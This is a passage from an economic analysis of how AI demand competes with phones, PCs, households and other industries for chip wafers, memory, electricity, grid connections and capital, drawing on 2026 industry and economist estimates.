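Epoch AI got the 12% by estimating each designer's chip sales from financial filings and other sources, adding unsold inventory for Nvidia and AMD, and converting the total into wafers using the size of each chip and the fraction of chips that work. It estimated total supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaling the result up because TSMC has only about 90% of the market. (The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) Total supply came to 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, of which the four designers used about 400,000.

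AI's true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and others, as well as the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres. Epoch AI also warns that the remaining 88% includes unused capacity and any errors in the estimates, not just chips for phones and PCs.

A second estimate of AI's share is much higher. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), Chiam, Xie and Wang of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The two estimates measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that AI's use of wafers grew fivefold in a year. Epoch AI measures AI's share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, while Chiam and colleagues measure its share of 3-nanometre wafers alone. In 2025 most AI processors were still made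 on the older processes in Epoch AI's range, and most 3-nanometre wafers went to phones and PCs. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to 3 nanometres in 2026. Chiam and colleagues also count the ordinary processors and networking chips that Epoch AI leaves out.

If AI has 86% of the 3-nanometre wafers, taking the rest would increase its supply by only 16% (100 ÷ 86). Its share would have risen by about 43% in the previous year, and at that pace AI would take the remaining wafers in five months.

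But 86% overstates how close AI is to the limit, because some phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process. TSMC plans to make 210,000 3-nanometre and 110,000 2-nanometre wafers a month by mid-2027, according to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). If AI took 86% of the 3-nanometre wafers and none of the 2-nanometre ones, it would have 56% of the total. Reallocation could then still increase AI's wafer supply about 1.8-fold, or a little less once AMD's 2-nanometre AI chips are included. To get those wafers, AI companies would have to outbid the phone makers again on the newer process.

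So far TSMC has given AI customers priority over consumer electronics, according to Chiam and colleagues. AI chips are larger and sell for more, and AI has driven most of TSMC's growth, whereas the phone and PC markets are saturated.

### How AI made ordinary memory expensive

HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. A factory that switches to HBM gives up about three gigabits of ordinary memory for every gigabit of HBM it makes. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the new HBM4. Their figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 but more than a fifth of DRAM wafers.

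AI also raises demand for ordinary memory, while HBM production reduces its supply. Nvidia's newest server racks carry 1,536 gigabytes of this memory for each general-purpose processor, three times as much as the previous generation. AI data centres are installing more of those processors, about one for every two AI chips rather than one for every four, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026).

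The effect on prices was large. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew about 4%. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies that shipments grew 4% from the previous quarter, so dividing revenue growth by shipment growth to get a 4.5-fold price rise mixes two different periods.

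Other data point to similar price rises. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker January 2026* (2026) forecast that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026. Combined with the revenue figure, this implies that prices rose about 3.8-fold. For NAND flash, the memory that stores files, Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) reports that revenue rose around 400% year on year while bits rose 14%, so the average price rose about 4.4-fold. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, puts the increase in memory costs at about 350%, or 4.5-fold.

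If DRAM output grew 24% while prices rose 3.8-fold, the elasticity of supply was roughly 0.16. The same calculation for flash gives 0.09. Both are close to the short-run value of 0.1 used in the earlier table of price rises. The true response to price was probably weaker, because memory makers would have increased output somewhat even without the price rise.

The shortage of ordinary memory has also made HBM harder to get. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to switch wafers to it. By early 2026, the two were about equally profitable, and in the second quarter HBM prices were lower than a year before, according to GamesBeat. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect AI chip companies to have to pay more for HBM in their 2027 contracts. Part of this competition comes from AI itself, since AI servers use so much of the ordinary memory.

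### What phone and PC makers lost

In its December 2026 forecast, IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall for two years in a row. The figures below come from Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, and 凤凰网 (2026), *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部*. The PC total for 2025 and the phone prices for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
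|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | not given | 180 million |

Phone shipments would then recover only slightly, to 982 million in 2028. Counterpoint is less pessimistic. GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) calculates that, on Counterpoint's November forecast, companies will ship 81 phones in 2027 for every 100 in 2025, compared with 75 on IDC's figures. IDC now expects more of the decline to come in 2027 than it did in August. It forecasts a 14% fall in 2026, down from 16.7% in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026), but has cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

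IDC expects cheap phones to account for all of the net decline in the phone market between 2025 and 2027. It forecasts that the number of phones under $200 will fall by 353 million, more than the 314 million fall in the whole market. Some of these phones will still be sold, but for more than $200. Memory makes up a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone, and people who buy cheap phones are less able to pay extra.

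Apple has lost much less. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter that ended in September, 12% more than a year earlier and a record for that quarter. Even so, it couldn't get all the chips it wanted. *Apple says advanced-node capacity tightens amid 2nm race* (Liu, 2026) reports that Tim Cook, then its chief executive, called the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity for phone processors the biggest limit on the company's expansion. *苹果录得史上最佳财年，内存涨价、折叠屏产能爬坡仍存压力* (郑, 2026) reports that supply constraints cut iPad revenue by 10% and that Apple raised the prices of iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple expected memory to be the main constraint on Macs and iPads in the following quarter. Cook's remark is consistent with TSMC giving AI companies priority, but it doesn't prove that they took Apple's wafers.

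Spending on memory shows more broadly who gave way. Counterpoint forecasts that the memory market will grow from 360 trillion won in 2025 to 1,500 trillion won ($975 billion) in 2026, and that the share going into servers will rise from 37% to 56% (The Korea Times, 2026). The next table converts these figures to dollars at the 2026 exchange rate and estimates how much memory each group gets. It assumes that total output grows by 24% and that prices rise equally for all buyers.

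| Buyers | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Change in memory received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $87 billion | $546 billion | +86% |
| Everyone else | $147 billion | $429 billion | −14% |

Phone makers, PC makers and other buyers outside data centres would pay almost three times as much for about 14% less memory. IDC expects both phone and PC shipments to fall by a very similar percentage in 2026. The match is partly luck, because different kinds of memory rose in price by different amounts and companies can change how much memory they put in each device. Many servers have nothing to do with AI, but so far consumer electronics have clearly given way to AI.

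Phone makers have also cut back less than one might expect after such a price rise. Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 while memory costs rose 4.5-fold, which implies that each 1% increase in the price of memory reduced phone production by only about 0.17%. Memory is just one part of a phone, so the phone's price rises by a much smaller percentage than the memory's. The earlier table assumed that other users would buy 0.5% less memory for each 1% increase in price. If they buy only 0.17% less, AI companies that already use half of the supply would have to pay about 27% more, rather than 14% more, to get 10% more memory. The true figure lies between these two if phone makers have also reduced the memory in each phone.

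### How soon factories can catch up

정 reports that TSMC's monthly 3-nanometre capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers at the end of 2025 and will reach 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 in mid-2027, an increase of about 70% in eighteen months. Some of the increase comes from converting 5-nanometre equipment, so total advanced capacity is growing more slowly. TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, mostly for advanced processes.

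Under these plans, TSMC's 3-nanometre output would be about a third higher in 2027 than in 2026, and AI's share of it would rise from just under 60% to 86%. Together, these changes would nearly double the number of 3-nanometre wafers that AI gets. Slightly more than half of that growth would come from other users, and AI cannot repeat that part of the gain.

TSMC can't expand much faster because it first needs more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house chip-making equipment. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for two years. Packaging may be easier to expand, since other companies can do some of the work. TSMC is reportedly considering increasing its CoWoS packaging capacity from roughly 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 260,000 by the end of 2028.

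New memory plants will take longer. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says memory makers began to respond to demand in late 2025, but substantial new supply will not arrive until 2028 (Cooper, *‘DRAM Will Double or Triple From Here’*, 2026). Counterpoint also expects the main new plants to start production in 2028 (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

Memory makers can get some extra output sooner. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* explains that moving to a finer process puts more bits on each wafer without requiring a new plant. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in a year. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and equipment.

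Forecasters have pushed back the date when they expect the shortage to end. In March 2026, Counterpoint thought it unlikely to ease before the second half of 2027, as PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'* reported. By December, IDC expected relief only in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources suggested 2029 or 2030. IDC also expects AI and other servers to receive new memory capacity first, so phone makers may wait longer than AI companies.

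The steepest price rises seem to be over, though the shortage continues. The research firm TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). That would be slower than in the previous quarter, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases. PC and phone makers are also struggling to pay more.

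### What AI owes to phones and games

Buyers of other products funded most of the technology that AI developers now take from consumer electronics. Nvidia developed its graphics processors mainly for video games, and by 2012 games had supported many years of work on chips that do many calculations in parallel. That year, researchers used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom.

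Phones played a similar role in manufacturing. TSMC began earning revenue from its 3-nanometre process in 2023, mainly from phone and PC chips. The first version was expensive and produced too many faulty chips. Apple and other consumer companies bought wafers made with it while TSMC improved the process, and AI chips moved to it in large numbers only about three years later. Phone processors suit a new process because they are small, so each defect wastes less of the wafer than it would with larger AI processors.

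A smaller consumer market could therefore make future AI chips more expensive or delay them. This risk looks modest for processors. Most of the phones disappearing from the market are cheap models, which seldom use the newest chips, and IDC expects total phone revenue to rise 1.9% in 2027. The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers has pushed some phone makers to adopt the 2-nanometre process earlier than planned. AI companies also spend enough now to pay for much of the development themselves.

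Memory makers may be more exposed. Their factories can run at 95% of capacity in a boom and as little as 50% in a severe downturn, according to *Memory Mania*. Consumer electronics companies can still buy memory if AI spending falls, so having fewer of them as customers makes a new plant a riskier investment. Long-term contracts with AI companies reduce this risk only if the AI companies can honour them in a downturn. Any resulting drop in investment would take years to affect AI's chip supply, so it matters mainly for a long takeoff.

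### Whether the shortage held AI back too

AI companies got more chips in 2026, but not as many as they wanted. Chiam and colleagues write that the largest cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have bought enough processors and memory. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Wei was relaying customers' comments about his own product, but rising rental prices for older AI chips also suggest that supply was short.

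This shortage came mostly from a lack of factories, not from phone makers holding on to their share. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. At TSMC's planned output, those wafers would increase AI's 3-nanometre supply by roughly a tenth.

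Those processors would also need memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 3% of the world's DRAM. At that rate, the 14% fall that IDC expects would free about 4%. Memory makers could produce about 15% more HBM if they used all of the freed wafers for it, given that each bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM. AI would gain less, because memory makers had already planned for weak consumer demand and AI servers need some of the freed capacity for ordinary memory.

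The larger cost to AI was the higher price of memory. At 2025 prices, the memory that server buyers are forecast to get in 2026 would cost about $160 billion instead of $546 billion. Businesses with ordinary servers pay part of that difference of nearly $400 billion, but it is large even compared with the roughly $1 trillion that companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Competing buyers in the consumer market contributed to the high price by continuing to buy memory as it became more expensive. AI companies got most of the memory they bid for, but they had less money left for processors, buildings and power.

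## Does AI lose power and grid equipment to other users?

Data centres can usually pay more for electricity than the other users who want it, so AI rarely loses power to a higher bidder. It loses time instead, because a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection or a transformer. A "power shortage" can be a shortage of any of four things:

- energy, the total electricity that users draw over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh)
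- capacity, the power that generators can deliver at the busiest hour, in gigawatts (GW)
- a connection that lets a user draw power at a particular site
- equipment, such as the gas turbines that generate electricity and the transformers that change its voltage

Most of the waiting times in the table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA).

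| | Scarce in 2026? | Who else wants it | Time to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy over a year | Not worldwide | Factories, air conditioning, electric vehicles, heating | Supply grows every year |
| Capacity at the peak hour | In some regions | Air conditioners in hot weather, heat pumps in cold weather | Years for a gas plant, less for solar |
| A connection at a given site | In many places | Factories, power stations, ordinary data centres | Often five to ten years |
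| Equipment | Yes | Power companies, grid operators, factories | Two to three years for a transformer, about five for a gas turbine |

### Plenty of energy, but not everywhere

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the world's consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency's April forecast is that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of demand. Its November forecast is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

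The April forecast implies that data centres will add about 93 TWh a year. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030 as the Age*, the IEA expects renewable output alone to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, more than ten times as much. Other users will take most of the new electricity. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* lists data centres, electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps as sources of growth in rich countries. Worldwide, the agency expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in energy demand to 2035, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

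AI's own share is smaller still. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times their 2025 level, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. If AI could take at most 10%, then by the share rule it would reach that ceiling in about eight years if its use kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, and in a little over four if its use doubled every year.

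Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some regions than in others. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that their share of US electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.8% in 2025. Spencer and Singh put the share as high as 20% to 30% in the states and metropolitan areas where data centres cluster.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia, is short of capacity when demand peaks. It holds auctions that pay generators to be available in a future year. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, mostly because of data centres, while its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply for that year.

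### Why AI can outbid a smelter

Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of power, including its chips. If that investment lasts five years, it costs about $9,000 per kilowatt each year. Running one kilowatt all year takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the cost of AI computing by about 7%.

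An aluminium smelter is far more sensitive to the price of electricity. It uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours to make a tonne of metal, and at the same 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that electricity would cost $1,120. If aluminium sells for $3,000 a tonne, electricity takes up more than a third of the revenue, and doubling the electricity price would probably close the smelter. The smelter's revenue is only about 21 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, before any costs, while an AI data centre has to earn more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour just to cover its buildings and chips.

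In an open market, AI would take power mainly from energy-intensive factories, while households would mostly pay more for what they already use. A typical US household spends roughly 2% of its income on electricity, so it would still run its refrigerator and most of its lights if the price doubled.

AI companies can also afford to build new supply. Spencer and Singh calculate that an AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station. Paying for a nuclear plant of the same capacity would therefore add only 10% to 20% to the project's cost, though the company would still have to wait for the plant to be built.

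### Queues, tariffs and votes

Grid operators study each application for a connection to check that the grid can carry the extra load, and they may have to build new lines before connecting the applicant. They don't usually sell connections to the highest bidder. Many applicants have no firm plans, which slows the process for everyone.

Spencer and Singh report that the queue of large users asking to connect to ERCOT, the main Texas grid, grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW by January 2026. The grid's record demand is 85 GW. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the 2024 queue, so an AI company in Texas is mostly waiting behind other data centres rather than factories. Many projects in the queue will never go ahead.

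Grid operators can also ration connections. In Alberta, Canada, developers applied to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. Singapore allocates data centre capacity in rounds. Under rules like these, developers cannot get more power by offering to pay more.

Regulated tariffs do less to hold AI back. From January 2027, Virginia will put large, steady users in a separate rate class with minimum charges and exit fees. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what other large customers pay. Electricity is a small share of AI's cost, so a higher tariff would probably discourage speculative applications for grid connections more than serious ones.

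Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. This may not be faster, because turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years. Spencer and Singh estimate that reliable onsite supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, since the site can't share spare plants with other grid users. Data centres that generate their own power therefore lengthen the wait for turbines, including for power companies. Only about a fifth of the planned onsite gas projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building by early 2026.

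Although households can't outbid data centres, they can vote to restrict them. On 3 November 2026, US voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

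Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US data centre projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. They expect worldwide investment in data centres to average nearly $200 billion a quarter from 2026 to 2030. Comparing the two figures overstates the loss, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer turned away by one town can try another. But each new site requires another application and perhaps another wait for a grid connection.

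### When new demand brings new supply

High prices should persuade somebody to build more power stations, but Crosier and colleagues describe a reason why investors might hold back. In their model, the price P adjusts until demand equals supply:

I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

I is the power ordinary customers would use at a starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, and X is the power data centres would use at that price. F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of I and X that each group still buys at price P, and S is total generating capacity. In the Texas example, ordinary demand starts at 55 GW and grows 3% a year, while data centre demand starts at 8 GW and grows by 6 GW a year.

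In the model, a single investor owns all the power stations and decides how much effort to put into building more. Each new plant sells electricity but also lowers the price that every existing plant earns. At the starting values, 1% more supply lowers the price by about 1.4%, so the investor's total revenue falls. Building becomes profitable only as demand growth raises the price, and it stops being profitable once there are enough plants, even if data centres keep arriving. In the simulations, the price rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 over six years. If developers instead kept adding plants at roughly their 2015 to 2025 pace, the price would reach only about $33 on average.

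The effect is probably weaker in reality. A newcomer that owns no other plants doesn't care if its new plant lowers the price other generators receive, and Crosier and colleagues leave competition between generators to future work. The investor in the model also stops counting revenue after six years, so a plant that opens in the fifth year looks almost worthless, even though power stations last for decades.

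The model also underestimates how much AI companies can pay. It implies that at $48 per megawatt-hour, data centres would use 72% of the electricity they would use at $30, compared with 55% for ordinary customers. But the extra $18 would add less than 2% to the cost of AI computing in the earlier calculation, so AI companies would have little reason to cut their use by 28%. Ordinary customers would therefore have to give up more electricity than the model predicts.

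AI companies are better placed to solve this problem than independent investors, because they buy power and so benefit when new plants lower its price. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. By the end of that year, they had also made agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, though the first should start only around 2030.

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, model AI and renewable power growing together. A policymaker first chooses how much renewable capacity to build for AI, and a developer then chooses how capable to make its AI. Reaching capability x takes energy equal to

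k × x^(1 + α)

where k is the energy per unit of computing and α measures how steeply the computing needed rises with capability. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times as much energy.

The outcome depends on whether the market value of capability rises as fast as this energy use. In what Gui and Dai call market-led scaling, it does, so the developer aims for the most capable system it can build and uses fossil power when renewable power runs out. New renewable plants then support more AI without replacing all the fossil fuel. In resource-led scaling, value rises more slowly than energy use, so energy costs limit how capable a system the developer builds, and more renewable power leads directly to more capable AI.

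Gui and Dai think that AI near today's frontier may be market-led, which fits with electricity's small share of AI's cost. If so, a rival that bought up renewable power would increase AI's emissions rather than slow its progress, as long as fossil plants had spare capacity. Their model includes only one planning period, so it doesn't cover what happens while everyone waits for new plants.

Whether AI's demand displaces other users therefore depends on how much spare capacity there is and how soon more can be added. Spencer and Singh note that extra demand can lower prices where there is surplus capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. Crosier and colleagues cite a regression study in which real prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the US states where demand grew fastest. They doubt this will continue, because the grid had much more unused capacity in those years than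 it is likely to have now.

Even a tight grid usually has spare capacity outside its busiest hours. Spencer and Singh report that existing power systems could absorb all the data centres expected by 2035 if these reduced their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. They could do this by running on batteries or postponing some of their computing. An AI company would lose 1% of its annual computing by shutting down completely for 88 hours, but a full year's computing by waiting another year for a connection. Reducing demand is harder for operators that have promised customers uninterrupted service or can't see which of their tenants' computing could wait. Research computing has no outside customers waiting for it, so it should be among the easiest to postpone.

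### How near the physical ceilings are

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when growing demand would reach the Earth's physical limits. Its formula is the share rule with a fixed supply, so the time left is k divided by the growth rate of demand, where k is ln(ceiling / present demand).

If human energy use grew 15% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of data centre electricity use, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 61 years. Waste heat sets a second limit. At the same growth rate, the heat from human energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years.

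Even these dates are too early, because the calculation assumes that the world's entire energy use grows at 15% a year. If data centres' 2025 electricity use grew at that rate, it would take about 100 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth. A takeoff could raise the growth rate, but data centres' electricity use would have to grow nearly 150-fold every year to reach this ceiling within three years. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect higher energy prices to slow AI's growth before it comes near any physical limit.

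Over a few years, AI's electricity use is limited in practice by how fast companies can connect new sites, and chip supply may limit it first. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which roughly matches the growth they forecast. If other users released more power than that, AI companies would lack the chips to use the excess.

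In a takeoff lasting eighteen months, most of the available power would come from sites that were already running or nearly finished. The performance per watt of leading AI chips improves by 30% to 40% a year, so a developer that replaced all its chips could do about 1.6 times as much computing with the same power after eighteen months. AI could also take over power from ordinary data centres. AI-focused sites use a little under a third of all data centre electricity, so this could at most roughly triple their supply. However, many older buildings can't power or cool the newest servers. The power that an AI server draws in a given space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and Spencer and Singh expect a further fourfold rise by 2027.

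A turbine ordered at the start of such a takeoff would arrive years after it ended. So, as with chips, competition for turbines and transformers would slow AI mainly by reducing how much of this equipment developers have when the takeoff begins.

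## Do capital and skilled people flow away from AI or towards it?

In 2026, money and skilled people mostly flowed towards AI. AI companies could pay more than most other borrowers and employers, so housebuilders and factory owners were more likely to go without the loans and workers they wanted. Economists disagree about how much other investment AI displaced. The amount matters for takeoff mainly because it shows how strongly other industries can compete with AI for resources.

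### How one borrower crowds out another

A company that borrows to build a data centre draws on the same pool of savings as a family that takes out a mortgage. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) explains how borrowing for AI can displace other borrowing. Near full employment, private borrowers already use all the credit available at the current interest rate. A large new borrower has to offer a higher rate, which raises the rate for everyone, and other borrowers then drop projects that were barely worth doing. Economists usually apply this argument to government deficits, but a boom in private borrowing can have the same effect.

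The argument that AI investment crowds out other investment fails when many people are out of work. A builder can then hire idle electricians without taking them from another site, and the electricians spend their wages at other companies. Those companies may then invest more, which economists call crowding in. Krugman thinks the United States was close enough to full employment in 2026 for crowding out to be a real concern, since unemployment was fairly low and inflation high. The case for crowding out was weaker a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, 2026) describes a weak labour market in 2025 alongside strong growth.

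AI can also raise interest rates through the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). When AI companies bid up the prices of chips, power and construction, inflation rises, and the Fed responds by raising its short-term rate. In a November speech, John Williams, president of the New York Fed, named AI investment as one of three causes of inflation, along with tariffs and geopolitical conflict (Duprey, 2026, *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*). The Fed's rate was then between 3.75% and 4%, and markets expected another quarter-point increase on 9 December. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed added that people who have grown rich on AI shares spend some of that wealth, which increases demand before AI has made the economy more productive (Schneider, 2026, *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*).

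### Why higher rates hurt houses more than chips

If AI companies and housebuilders paid the same higher rate, one might expect both to cut back. But the effect of a rate depends on how long an asset lasts. Krugman, in *Warning*, points out that interest rates matter much more for an asset that will still produce income in 20 years than for one that will be obsolete in a few. An asset that earns the same amount every year for n years is worth

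V = annual income × [1 − (1 + i)^(−n)] / i

where i is the interest rate. The table applies this to assets that earn $100 a year, using a rise from 6% to 7.3%. US mortgage rates rose by about that much in 2026. The lifetimes are illustrative.

| Asset | Lifetime | Value at 6% | Value at 7.3% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 5 years | $421 | $407 | −3.4% |
| Power plant | 30 years | $1,376 | $1,204 | −12.5% |
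| House | 60 years | $1,616 | $1,350 | −16.5% |

In Krugman (2025), *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, the investor Paul Kedrosky puts equipment at 65% to 70% of a data centre's cost. If two-thirds of a data centre's value lies in chips that last five years and the rest in buildings and power systems that last thirty, the same rise in rates reduces its value by about 6%, still much less than the loss on a house. If compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, a developer whose budget buys 6% less of it falls behind by less than a month.

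The short lifetime of AI chips also has a disadvantage. If housebuilding stopped for a year, the stock of houses would be almost unchanged, whereas in the GATE model about 30% of AI chips drop out of use each year. So although an AI company can easily tolerate a higher interest rate, it can't go long without new funding.

### Krugman and Goldman Sachs

Krugman argues that this is already happening on a large scale. He notes that since the beginning of 2023, US business investment in information processing and software has risen a great deal as a percentage of GDP, while all other investment has fallen. He also reproduces a chart by the financier Steve Rattner in which data centre construction rises while the construction of housing, offices and factories declines. The AI boom hardly slowed as interest rates rose, as one would expect from the table above.

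Two months earlier, Goldman Sachs economists had reached a very different conclusion, finding that AI companies' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. They estimated that this might have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion, compared with AI investment of about $600 billion (2% of US GDP) in 2026. By this estimate, each dollar of AI investment displaced less than two cents of other investment through interest rates.

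They differ partly because they measured different things. Krugman's "tech" category includes ordinary business software and office computers but leaves out the buildings that house AI chips. He had complained in the conversation with Kedrosky that such a category both includes too much and leaves too much out. Goldman Sachs instead built its measure of AI investment from company accounts, counting the largest US cloud companies' spending above their 2022 levels.

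Krugman's chart shows shares of GDP. Investment that stays constant becomes a smaller share of a growing economy, so a falling line doesn't necessarily mean that companies are investing less. In the first quarter of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, total private fixed investment grew 7.1%, of which information technology contributed 7.6 percentage points, so all other investment subtracted half a point. It subtracted about 0.1 points in the second quarter and 0.3 in the third. Spending on housing and other structures was falling, but non-technology investment as a whole was close to flat.

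The dates matter at least as much, because Goldman's economists wrote in August and could not have included the especially fast rise in interest rates that Krugman reports for September in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026). He reports that the 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% at the start of October. Krugman thinks AI's demand for funds is the biggest cause of the rise, but he also says that the war triggered it and that investors made it worse by selling bonds to reduce their debts.

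Goldman's figures imply that non-AI investment falls by about $200 billion for each percentage point that AI adds to borrowing costs. The next table compares the two estimates by applying that ratio to larger shares of the 1.3-point rise in mortgage rates, assuming that companies' borrowing costs rose by the same amount. Neither Krugman nor Goldman made this calculation.

| Rise in rates due to AI | Other investment lost | Loss per dollar of AI investment |
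|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points (Goldman, August) | $10 billion | 2 cents |
| 0.33 points (a quarter of the rise) | $65 billion | 11 cents |
| 0.65 points (half) | $130 billion | 22 cents |
| 1.3 points (all of it) | $260 billion | 43 cents |

So a large part of the disagreement is over how much of the rise in rates AI caused, which neither of them has measured for the period since September. Krugman reaches his answer by arguing against other explanations, such as fear of a US government default or of runaway inflation. He doesn't separate AI's effect on construction from the effects of tariffs, empty offices or the end of an earlier wave of factory building, any of which could also have reduced it.

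The table probably understates the total loss, because Goldman's $10 billion covers companies' investment and leaves out most of the effect on housing. Goldman also identifies two kinds of displacement that don't depend on interest rates. Companies with large bills for AI services cut other software spending, and data centres take construction workers and equipment from other projects.

Evidence since October supports Krugman on the direction of the effect. According to Duprey, Williams described a "two-track" economy in his November speech, in which AI investment and spending by wealthier households were holding growth up at around 2.75% while housebuilding and investment in non-AI structures had weakened over recent quarters. In *Work to Do*, the economist Claudia Sahm (2026) read the same speech as a signal that the Fed would raise rates in December. But this evidence only shows which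 sectors are weak, and investment in structures was already declining in 2025, before rates jumped, so it doesn't settle whether AI displaced $10 billion or $260 billion.

### Whether foreign money makes room for both

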